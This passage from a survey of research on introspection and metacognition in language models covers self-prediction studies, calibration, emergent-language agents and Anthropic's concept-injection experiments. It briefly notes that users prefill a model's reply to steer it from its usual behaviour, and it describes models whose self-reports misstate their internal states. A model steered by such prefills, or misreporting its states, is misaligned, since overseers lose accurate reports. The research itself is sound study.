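One version of this proposal comes from the philosopher of language Gareth Evans (not the Richard Evans who built the Apperception Engine). Evans distinguished *producers* of a name, who deal directly with what it names and can add new information about it, from *consumers*, who rely on existing information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we all succeed in referring to him. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod considers a version without that requirement. On this version, language models are consumers too, though unlike us they are never producers.

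Grindrod's other version uses Millikan's account of language, on which expressions survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers. "I'm not sure" lets a hearer give a statement less weight. A particular use of the expression belongs to the expression's lineage if this usefulness helps explain why it was reproduced. An ant that happens to trace the words in sand isn't using them, because their usefulness had nothing to do with its path. Grindrod suggests that a language model does use them, because training has made it sensitive to the factors that lead people to write them. Grindrod acknowledges that this explanation works rather differently from the explanation of why people use them.

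On either version, "I'm not sure" means in a model's reply what it means in English, whether or not training selected any state for tracking uncertainty. The meaning depends on other people, but so does the meaning of "Aristotle" when I use it. If nothing in the model corresponds to the words, the report is false or unfounded, but not meaningless. This proposal therefore explains how a model's self-reports can be meaningful without showing that it monitors itself. It also suggests that a model that learned only from text can pass on what others have found out about lakes, but might be a producer when it accurately reports its own uncertainty, since it would have a direct connection to that uncertainty that none of the people who wrote its training text had.

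Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, and that a state's history doesn't determine what it means. "Postage stamp", for example, is connected with payment, letters and delivery, and it would still apply to stamps made of glass or too small to see. They conclude that working out what a model's states mean requires looking at how the states relate to each other, and that the model's training data or objective can't settle it.

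A state would then count as doubt if it had the right connections to error, checking, asking and declining. It wouldn't need to have been selected for anything, and its content would be original because the connections are the model's own. Piantadosi and Hill say that models increasingly have an explicit sense of how much they know, and cite work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues on whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

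But a model could learn that doubt goes with checking, and certainty with confidence, entirely from what people write about doubt, just as a doctor can know a great deal about fever without having one. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly proposes that if a model's states are about the world, this is because people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. Human doubts also leave traces in writing, and these could give a model the concept of being unsure, but something more would have to connect that concept with the model's own failing searches.

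### Functions and goals

Nelson and Narens's definition of metacognition requires control as well as monitoring, so we can also ask whether a model's response to its uncertainty is its own action. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the answer depends on the kind of training.

Butlin uses AlexNet, which learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, as an example of a system that isn't an agent. After each image, the training procedure supplied the correct label and adjusted the weights. AlexNet probably has a pattern of activations that occurs when an image shows a panda, and that causes the output "panda" because of that correlation. This satisfies Dretske's conditions for action, but although AlexNet's states have functions, as a heart does, AlexNet pursues no goal.

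In reinforcement learning, the feedback doesn't identify the correct output, and each output affects what input comes next. A system can therefore learn to do something that brings no reward in itself but leads to a situation where reward is available. One method, *Q-learning*, estimates the total future reward, *Q*, for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate in proportion to

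*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program has drafted an answer, and submitting it unchecked is worth 0.6 points on average. Checking it earns no points, but submitting a checked answer is worth 0.9. The program's estimate for checking starts at 0. With γ = 0.9, the correction is based on 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, so after enough repetitions the estimate approaches 0.81. Because this is more than 0.6, the program learns to check before it submits. It checks because of what checking leads to, which Butlin calls *instrumental* behaviour and regards as the mark of an agent.

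A model trained only to predict text isn't an agent by this standard, because its outputs never affected its later inputs during training. It may write "Let me check that", but only because such words tend to come next in human writing. If post-training rewards right answers, and replies that include a check are right more often, the model then writes the same words because replies containing them were rewarded more often.

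Butlin gives no verdict on chatbots trained with reinforcement learning. They seem to meet the conditions, since each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole reply. One could object that the whole reply is a single output. The task would then resemble choosing between slot machines, where one choice doesn't change the situation for the next, and Butlin doesn't generally count systems that do such tasks as agents. The objection is weaker for a model that learns to run searches or test its own code, because its actions determine what it reads next.

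Butlin also argues that a system that learns from examples to copy an agent's behaviour exactly still isn't an agent, because the usefulness of the behaviour explains only where the examples came from. Suppose a large model learns through rewards to check its arithmetic whenever it multiplies long numbers, because that is where it makes mistakes. Engineers then train a smaller model to predict the large one's replies. The smaller model will also check long multiplications, though it may make most of its own mistakes in subtraction. Its habit of checking reflects the self-monitoring of another machine, the large model it learned from.

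## 2022 to 2026: do a language model's reports about itself draw on the model or on human text?

A small model that copies a larger one's replies may learn to check its long multiplications even if it has no special trouble with them. Language models in general copy people in a similar way. Their training text contains diaries, interviews with novelists and exam advice, in which people describe how they think. The *imitation problem* is that a model that learns to predict this text will produce such descriptions whether or not they fit what happens inside it.

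In late 2024, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's language model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process (*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, 2025). The model wrote six lines, then listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It claimed to have pictured the elephants standing together on the savanna, and to have read the poem aloud several times, making small changes until it felt right. The model could not read anything aloud, and this version did not draft and revise before replying. But a human poet might well work that way, and the model had learned from what human writers say about their work.

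A true claim may be harder to assess than the false ones, which at least show that something is wrong. The model also wrote that it had chosen a simple scheme of rhyming couplets. This is partly true, because the rhyme in the first two lines influenced the later ones as the model produced the poem word by word. But the model might have written the same sentence even if it had produced the poem differently, just because poets often mention their rhyme schemes.

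### What a mimic's words can show

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober base an argument about consciousness on a similar problem. They argue that if we met aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume they were conscious, because it would be an implausible stroke of luck if only humans were. They make an exception for machines designed to mimic superficial signs of consciousness.

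Schwitzgebel's blog post *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024) bases its account of mimicry on evolutionary biology. Some harmless flies have a wasp's yellow and black stripes. In wasps the stripes go with a sting, but the flies have them because birds avoid wasps. Once we know an insect is a mimic, its stripes are no longer evidence that it can sting. Similarly, people who say "hello" are normally conscious, but a toy says it because its makers copied people.

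The same argument applies to self-monitoring. When a person says "I'm not sure", they are usually having some difficulty remembering or deciding. A language model learned the phrase from people, so we can't infer from the phrase alone that the model is having difficulty, though it may be.

Post-training complicates the comparison, because penalising a model's wrong answers can tie its hedging to its own past mistakes. In slides for a talk, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) call it an intermediate case when mimics begin to evolve independently of the species they copied. A language model trained with such penalties seems to be intermediate in much the same way.

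### Does the state cause the report?

Comșa and Shanahan propose counting a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This test doesn't depend on how human the report sounds. They call the definition lightweight because it doesn't require the model to know itself directly, or better than others know it. It also doesn't require consciousness.

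They conclude that the account of the elephant poem fails, because they consider it far more plausible that the model was imitating human reports than that real processes matching the account caused the model to write it. A generous reader could still match parts of the account to such processes. For instance, "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activity in the early layers that represents those characteristics.

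Their second case concerns the *sampling temperature*, a setting that no human writer has. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the temperature determines how often the system picks the less likely ones. In effect, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5, they become about 0.94 and 0.06, so the system nearly always picks the likelier token. At 2, they become about 0.67 and 0.33, so the less likely token appears much more often.

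The user or developer sets the temperature, and the model doesn't receive the number. When Comșa and Shanahan asked an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants, consider what the sentence suggested about the temperature, and finish with "HIGH" or "LOW". At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH".

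Here the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model bases its report on reasoning about that style. Comșa and Shanahan therefore accept this as a minimal case of introspection, though they stress that the model's answers weren't always right and that they did not try to measure how often they were. Human text still helped, since the training data probably included explanations of temperature and examples of its effects, but the model could not have learned from that text which temperature it was running at.

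### What an outsider could tell

Anyone else could have read the sentence about the relentless hordes and reached the same conclusion. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition for this reason. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly says he has a fever. His temperature caused the reading, which led to his report, but he hasn't introspected. By contrast, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out, people can know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour or consulting outside evidence.

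Song and colleagues therefore require *privileged access*. They define a model as introspecting only if it gets information about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any process an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes, as long as such an outsider would make more.

They first checked how well models judge their own temperature. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual sentence, a crazy one or one that was neither, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. They ran each combination three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 attempts per model. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always answered "HIGH" after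 a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

The second study compared a model's judgement of its own sentence with other models' judgements of the same sentence, using only fairly low and fairly high temperatures. The models were no better at judging themselves than at judging each other, but none did better than chance. This is evidence against models being able to report their temperature reliably. It is only weak evidence about privileged access in general, because models that are all guessing will score the same even if each has privileged access to some other aspect of itself. Song and colleagues leave open that larger or better models might introspect.

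Their definition suits their practical purpose. If an outside evaluator could work out everything in a model's reports just as easily, we might as well use the evaluator. But the definition is less suitable for metacognition. Version A of the quiz program computes its confidence from the details of its search, and someone with a printout of the search could compute the same number just as easily. The program would then have no privileged access compared with that person, but it would compared with a viewer at home who saw only the question and the answer. Whether the program monitors itself shouldn't depend on who has the printout. Privileged access is still useful as *evidence*, because if an outsider can't match a model's reports from the same text, the model must be using something besides the text.

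### Can a model predict itself?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model could tell which questions it would answer correctly. They had it answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they trained it on 20 examples labelling the question as known and 10 labelling it as unknown. The model learned to estimate its chance of success from the question alone, although its estimates were less reliable on new kinds of task.

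This resembles version B of the quiz program, since the labels came from the model's own successes and failures. But a good score on this test doesn't show that the model used any information about itself, because some questions are hard for almost everyone.

Felix Binder and colleagues addressed this difficulty in *Looking Inward* (2024) by using a second model as the outsider. They trained the first model to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character, without writing the reply first. They trained the second on a record of the first model's behaviour, so that both had the same kind of evidence. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better. For example, Llama 3 70B was right about itself just under half the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right about Llama a little less than a third of the time. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks,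 and Comșa and Shanahan describe it as small.

One explanation is that the model began to compute its reply and then reported a feature of it, much as someone who wonders whether she knows the French word for "owl" starts trying to recall it. Some would call this simulation rather than introspection, but the first model can simulate the reply more faithfully because it is the process being simulated. That seems to be a real difference between knowing about oneself and knowing about a similar system.

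Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models questions such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences themselves. For example, a model might give "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" a higher probability than the same sentence with "is". If a model answers from its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a closely related model. The models often answered correctly, but the study found no evidence of this closer match. Most English speakers know that "are" is right, so a model could answer correctly without drawing on its own probabilities.

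The two results may be compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for an ability that had appeared without such training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that some of the models in the second study were fairly small. Self-prediction might require a larger model or specific training. The negative result also covers only grammar and word choice, where models trained on similar text know much the same things, so introspection has less to add.

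### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested untrained self-prediction more broadly. Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, contains 796 items in four tasks, and the model has to respond without reasoning in writing first:

- **Predicting a word.** The model says which word will come at a given place, from first to tenth, in its reply to a prompt.
- **Predicting a decision.** It estimates which of two options it would choose in a moral dilemma after thinking at length.
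- **Identifying a question.** It sees one of its own replies and picks out which of five similarly worded questions produced it.
- **Giving clues.** It writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word.

The models named between 38 and 60 per cent of the words correctly. They identified the right question between 36 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The clue game was too easy, since every model scored above 90 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B led on the first two tasks, Grok 4.1 Fast was best at identifying questions, and GPT-4o was best at the clue game.

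On average, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.021), but Naphade and colleagues describe the comparison group both as all the other models and as the best-scoring ones, so it is unclear how demanding the comparison was. They also argue that the models' ordinary answers vary too much for memorised responses to explain their success. Yet for the moral dilemmas, the two most similar answers had an average similarity of 0.94, where identical answers score 1. The evidence suggests, though not very firmly, that models have some privileged access without training.

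Their most striking claim concerns the dilemmas. They had a model reason through each dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They then compared this with the model's prediction and with its "gut" answer, given without reasoning and without being asked to predict anything. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart:

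KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = sum over the options of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose that after reasoning the model chooses the first option 90 per cent of the time. If it predicted 80 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If its immediate answer, given without reasoning, was an even split, the divergence is about 0.37. In this example the prediction contains information about the model's considered decision that its immediate answer doesn't.

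GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on average, with predictions much closer to its considered choices than its gut answers were. It seems too strong to say, as Naphade and colleagues do, that this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behaviour. Asking for a prediction may lead a model to process the dilemma more carefully, and a more careful answer would be closer to the considered one even if the model had no access to its long-term behaviour. Their examination of another model supports this reading, because asking for a prediction made that model take account of more of the text. Asking people "What would you decide if you slept on it?" may also change their answer by making them think.

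They also studied how self-prediction could arise without anyone training for it. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer 500 prompts with responses whose first or second word they had drawn at random from a list of 50. The model then became better at predicting its first or second word when asked, although the training had included no such questions. Human writing can't explain this improvement, because nobody had ever associated those words with those prompts. But a simple association between the prompt and the word might produce both the word and the prediction, without one part of the model monitoring another.

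### Reporting preferences that nobody wrote down

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied models' reports about their decisions using random training targets, which are a good way to rule out imitation. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options, such as two flats that differed in natural light, quiet and other features. For each kind of choice, they gave each feature a random weight. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When later asked how heavily they weighed each feature, the models gave answers that matched the random weights reasonably well. Further training in reporting made their answers more accurate.

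A model that relied on what people write about choosing a flat would get the randomly chosen weights wrong, so its answers must depend on what training did to it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* mentions a similar result by Jan Betley and colleagues, whose models learned to make risky decisions and could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks.

Neither result requires privileged access in the strict sense. An outsider with a list of the model's choices could estimate the weights statistically, and the model might do something similar by working out how it would choose in a few imaginary cases. That would still be a way of finding out about itself. A more troublesome possibility is that training left two traces in the network, one that makes the model favour quiet flats and one that makes it say quiet is important. If someone then changed only the first, the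 model would still report a preference it no longer had.

Binder and colleagues retrained a model so that its behaviour changed. The model's predictions of its own behaviour moved towards the new behaviour, as one would expect if they drew on the process that produces it. But the retraining might have changed the behaviour and the predictions together, so a cleaner test would alter a particular state directly and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

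Liu and colleagues describe a study by Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer that tested whether models could report how they weigh different factors, without first training preferences into them. GPT-5 could do this about as well as people can, but GPT-4o could not. Plunkett and colleagues did get fairly accurate reports from GPT-4o about the weightings they had trained into it, so it is hard to tell from these two studies exactly when the ability appeared.

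### Acting on doubt

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman adapted the kinds of test that psychologists use on animals instead of relying on self-reports. In one game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, much as Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test. If the model knows what it knows, it should keep the questions it can answer. In the other game, the researcher tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and lets it try again. A model that can work out what it would have said should choose a different answer.

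Ackerman found that recent models had some ability of both kinds, though it was limited and varied with the situation. Carruthers's first-order explanation of the monkeys applies to the first game, because a model might pass on a question just because it looks hard. The explanation is less convincing for the second game, because a model that must avoid its own earlier answer can't work out what that answer was from the question's difficulty. Even so, an outsider who knew which mistake was most tempting would often make the right choice. The best evidence would come from questions on which the model makes unusual mistakes.

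These games avoid the imitation problem in its simplest form, since the model doesn't have to describe its thinking. They test control as well as monitoring, and models often fail to combine the two. According to Liu and colleagues, leading models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with the task, and models that reason at length predict no better than others. Sometimes a model contains information that would predict its failure but doesn't use it.

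### Where confidence and calibration stand

Liu and colleagues report that models' confidence ratings generally separate right answers from wrong ones only weakly or moderately well. A few studies found that commercial models did this better than people on particular tasks, such as predicting American football results, but these studies typically used fewer than 50 examples. Models are often overconfident. In one set of experiments, people adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done, but models struggled to do the same.

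The result depends on how researchers obtain a model's confidence. When they ask for a number from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the replies fall on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 works better. One study used confidence that models stated in words or numbers and found ratios of meta-d′ to d′ between about 0.62 and 0.92, where 1 is ideal. Another calculated confidence from token probabilities and found ratios between about 0.85 and 1.05. The two studies used different models and questions, so the difference may have several causes. But it fits the suspicion that a model's output probabilities contain information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out.

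Other work tests whether a model's expressions of doubt match its own uncertainty, rather than its accuracy. Leading models mostly fail this test, but they consistently do better when instructions tell them they have good metacognition or when training rewards accurate self-assessment. Imitating people who are careful about uncertainty could explain why a model given such instructions hedges more, but it less easily explains why the model hedges where it is uncertain.

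Training a model on another model's reasoning can also damage its self-assessment. In a study of digit-manipulation tasks, smaller models that learned from the written reasoning of larger ones became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the text described the larger models' difficulties rather than those of the smaller ones. Longer reasoning also improved the answers but made self-assessment harder, so better problem solving does not always bring better self-monitoring.

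Liu and colleagues conclude that language models do some of the things metacognition involves but do not yet have robust metacognition. They also warn that many of the findings are hard to compare because researchers have used such different models, questions and measures. Larger models generally do better, for example, but the evidence for this comes mainly from very small models and from very large ones whose makers have not revealed their size.

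### Machines that never read human text

One way to avoid the imitation problem is to study machines that had nothing to imitate. Pober and Schwitzgebel say their argument doesn't apply to AI that wasn't built on mimicry. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of simple networks that had never seen human language and had to develop their own signals. They don't claim that their networks are conscious, and their main finding is about self-monitoring.

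In each ten-step game, the two agents each receive a private number, 0, 1 or 2, which they see only at the start. Each also sees a *context*, a number from 0 to 5. At every step, an agent has to choose one action that depends on its own number and another that depends on its partner's. The correct action for the partner's number is

(partner's number + own context + step) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. If the partner's number is 2, the context is 4 and the step is 1, the total is 7 and the correct action is 1. An agent can't work this out without knowing its partner's number, so the two have to communicate. They can send one of six signals or stay silent, and sending a signal costs a little of their reward.

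Nobody gave the signals a meaning. After training, agents chose the correct action for their partner's number 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without communication. Each pair had its own code, and an agent from one pair often could not help an agent from another.

Wu and Xiao then gave each agent an *echo*, a copy of the signal it had just sent. A quarter of the time, the system replaced the echoed signal with a random one. An agent could do well at the game without using the echo. But when an experimenter forced a mismatch between the intended signal and the echo, the agent was on average 23 percentage points more likely to send something at the next step. Agents trained without an echo did not react this way.

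The designers supplied the echo, so the agents may merely have learned to use another input. To test this, Wu and Xiao trained ten more pairs whose "echo" was one of the agent's own signals from a different game. It had the same statistical properties but was useless for checking the latest signal. These agents learned to communicate about as well as the others, but a mismatch had almost no effect on them. In another version, the agents received both their own signal and their partner's, in random order and without labels. They learned to tell which signal was theirs, since a change to an agent's own signal made it 24 points more likely to speak, while a change to its partner's made it only 7 points more likely.

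Agents' reactions also depended on when the mismatch came. After an early mismatch, the next signal helped the partner a good deal, and agents sent one much more often. By the third step, the partner usually knew the number already, so another signal made little difference and agents rarely accepted the penalty for sending it. In a version where an agent's number could change during the game, the agent normally responded to a mismatch by signaling its new number instead of repeating the old signal.

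Wu and Xiao compare this with a thermostat, which also detects a difference and reacts to it, but aims for a temperature that someone else chose. In their agents, the standard of comparison is the signal the agent intended to send, and training rather than a person determined which signal went with which number. An observer who saw only the altered signal would not know it was wrong, so the agent is also using information the observer lacks.

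This is good evidence that monitoring and control of one's own output can develop without human descriptions of either. But the designers chose the reward, the penalty for speaking and the opportunity to hear an echo, and Wu and Xiao accept that this brings in some human knowledge. The behaviour also varied between pairs. With ordinary random errors in the echo, three of the ten pairs regularly sent a corrective signal, five did so less than a tenth of the time, and two hardly ever did.

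The experiment shows only that self-monitoring can arise without imitation. It doesn't show whether a language model's "I'm not sure" is an imitation, because a language model has had many human examples to imitate. The agents' self-monitoring is also narrower than doubt about whether an answer is right. If an agent misremembered its own number and so sent the wrong signal, the echo would match the signal it had meant to send, and the agent would have no mismatch to correct.

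## 2025 to 2026: experiments that read or alter a model's internal states

The ideal way to test whether a report depends on a particular state is to change that state and nothing else. This is very hard in a brain but fairly easy in a language model, whose activations are numbers that a researcher can read and overwrite. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this to nine of the company's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

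### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method, *concept injection*, adds the activation pattern for a chosen concept to a model's activations and asks whether the model notices. For the concept of bread, it goes like this:

1. The researcher types "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer just before the model replies.
2. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average. What remains is the *concept vector*, a list of numbers for whatever is special about bread.
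3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind. He asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. While the model processes this question and replies, he adds the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations in that layer.
5. On other trials he adds nothing, to see how often the model gives a false alarm.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers for each token (real layers have thousands). If the activations for bread are (5, 1, 2) and the average for other words is (2, 1, 3), the concept vector is (3, 0, −1). At a strength of 2, the researcher adds (6, 0, −2) to the layer's activations.

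Nothing in the new conversation mentions bread, so the model can't get the answer from the prompt. But a strong injection makes a model talk about bread whatever the question, and after a sentence or two it could infer from its own reply that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. In one example, he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

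Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". If a model reports an injection on 20 of 100 trials that have one and on none of 100 that don't, every "yes" is correct, but only 100 of its 180 "no" answers are, or about 56 per cent.

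Lindsey tested whether an injection just makes a model more inclined to say yes. He repeated the injections with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it said yes no more often than it did without them. He also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought only because the claim lets it mention the injected concept, such as bread. When he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it could mention bread without making that claim, but it still reported injections on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

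Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. Fourth, the model must have an internal representation *of* the state before reporting it. Suppose stimulating some neurons makes a model say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about", as people do, and then end with "love" only because of the stimulation. Its answer would be true, but it would have given it without first representing its own state internally. This is less likely to explain a correct answer when the model is asked whether it has an unexpected thought, since an impulse to say "bread" doesn't lead directly to "yes". But Lindsey says this is only indirect evidence and that he has not shown that the fourth condition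 holds.

### Unintended words and silent thoughts

Lindsey also ran three other kinds of experiment. In one, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did much better than chance at distinguishing the injected concept from the sentence. He didn't find this very surprising, because earlier work had shown that the middle layers of a network contain more abstract information than the words themselves.

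In the next experiment, Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but he filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually replied that it was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations *before* the filled-in answer, the model said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason the word had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. So the model's judgment of whether it had meant the word depended partly on what it had computed before the answer, and not just on whether the word suited the sentence.

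The made-up reasons resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who explained their choice of stockings by the knit. But this experiment has an advantage over the first because nobody told the model to look for injected thoughts. The ability also has a clearer possible use. Users sometimes write the start of a model's reply to lead it away from its usual behaviour, and Lindsey suggests that comparing a reply with earlier computations may help a trained model recognise this. If training favoured an internal state because it helped in this way, the state could have a function of its own under Millikan's and Dretske's theories.

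The last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations matched the concept vector for aquariums. The match was closer when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to, but both were above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the aquarium pattern had faded by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the words they wrote. Lindsey points out that a model could do this without any introspective awareness. Instructions to *write* about aquariums must also strengthen the pattern, and the same mechanism might respond to both kinds of instruction.

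Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best overall, but capability made little difference among the others. Models trained only to predict text gave many false alarms, and none of them did better on the first experiment than would be expected from those false alarms.

Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and notes that models don't encounter concept injection in training, so the experiment may misrepresent what they normally do. He used few different prompts, and a concept vector may carry more than the concept he intended. Models may have made up much of what they said about the injections, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". When he didn't explain injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness of the concept. The experiment with the filled-in answers worked best in a different layer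 from the others. He thinks models most likely have a collection of mechanisms that each do one job, rather than a general ability to inspect their own thoughts.

### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

People outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations, so other researchers have used models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's first experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When a concept was injected, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in at most 14 per cent.

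Qwen's mistakes give little sign that it had partial access to the injected concept. Partial access ought to produce related mistakes, as when someone who half sees a trumpet takes it for a trombone. But about three-quarters of the times Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The other wrong concepts Qwen named tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the ones Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

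They could also change how well a model named the injected concept without much changing how well it detected the injection. In the original experiment, the model says "Ok" after being told about the injections. Replacing that reply with the concept itself, such as "Bread", helped models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection, and it caused no false alarms. When the injection stopped before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often in the later layers. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones, in some cases after about 43 words instead of 12.

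Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. The model later names the concept correctly because the continuing injection makes it more likely to say "bread" in reply to almost anything. If so, a success in Lindsey's experiment combines two abilities, and only detection looks like self-monitoring. Detection alone would still be useful, just as it helps a student to notice that an answer seems wrong before she knows where the mistake is.

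A model's report of an injection doesn't always show that it detected one, because an injection can evidently make a model more willing to agree to odd claims of that general form. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen other strange questions while injecting concepts into it. At one setting, 29 per cent of the time it said that it had hands it could feel, and 16 per cent of the time it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In many layers it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself, though it had no evidence about the other model. In the best layers, it reported its own injections clearly more often than it made any of these errors, so a greater willingness to agree can't fully explain its reports in those layers.

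Lederman and Mahowald first took the difference between Qwen's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. They later lost confidence in this because the question about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it also reported few injections in the early layers. A short question about another model restored some of the difference, but they now regard the evidence as delicate.

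Models may also detect more than they report. When Qwen and Llama denied that there was an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on trials without one, but later layers reversed this. *Latent Introspection* (2026), by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, found something similar in a smaller Qwen model. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation and asked about it afterwards, so the model had to rely on stored results of its earlier processing. It reported the injection 0.3 per cent of the time, and 39.9 per cent when they added an accurate explanation of how such introspection might work to the prompt.

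### Predicting labels made from the model's own activations

Concept injection tests how a model responds to a state that somebody else put there. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tried to test whether models can report the states that ordinary sentences produce. (This is not the group that trained Othello-GPT.)

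Their sentences described right and wrong actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens, multiplied each number in the average by a fixed weight, and added up the results. Sentences with a high total got the label 1, and the rest got 0. They then showed the model a series of labeled sentences, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label a new one.

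The weights define a *direction* in the activations. One direction best separated moral sentences from immoral ones. Others were *principal components*, the directions along which the activations varied most across sentences. Models labelled new sentences better as they saw more examples. They did best on the moral direction and, among the principal components, did better on those that accounted for more of the variation. But they did worse than the theoretical best, and Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what goes on inside them.

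They also told models to write new sentences that would get a particular label, and the models often could. But if the examples with label 1 are all about kindness, a model can write another sentence about kindness without any information about its activations.

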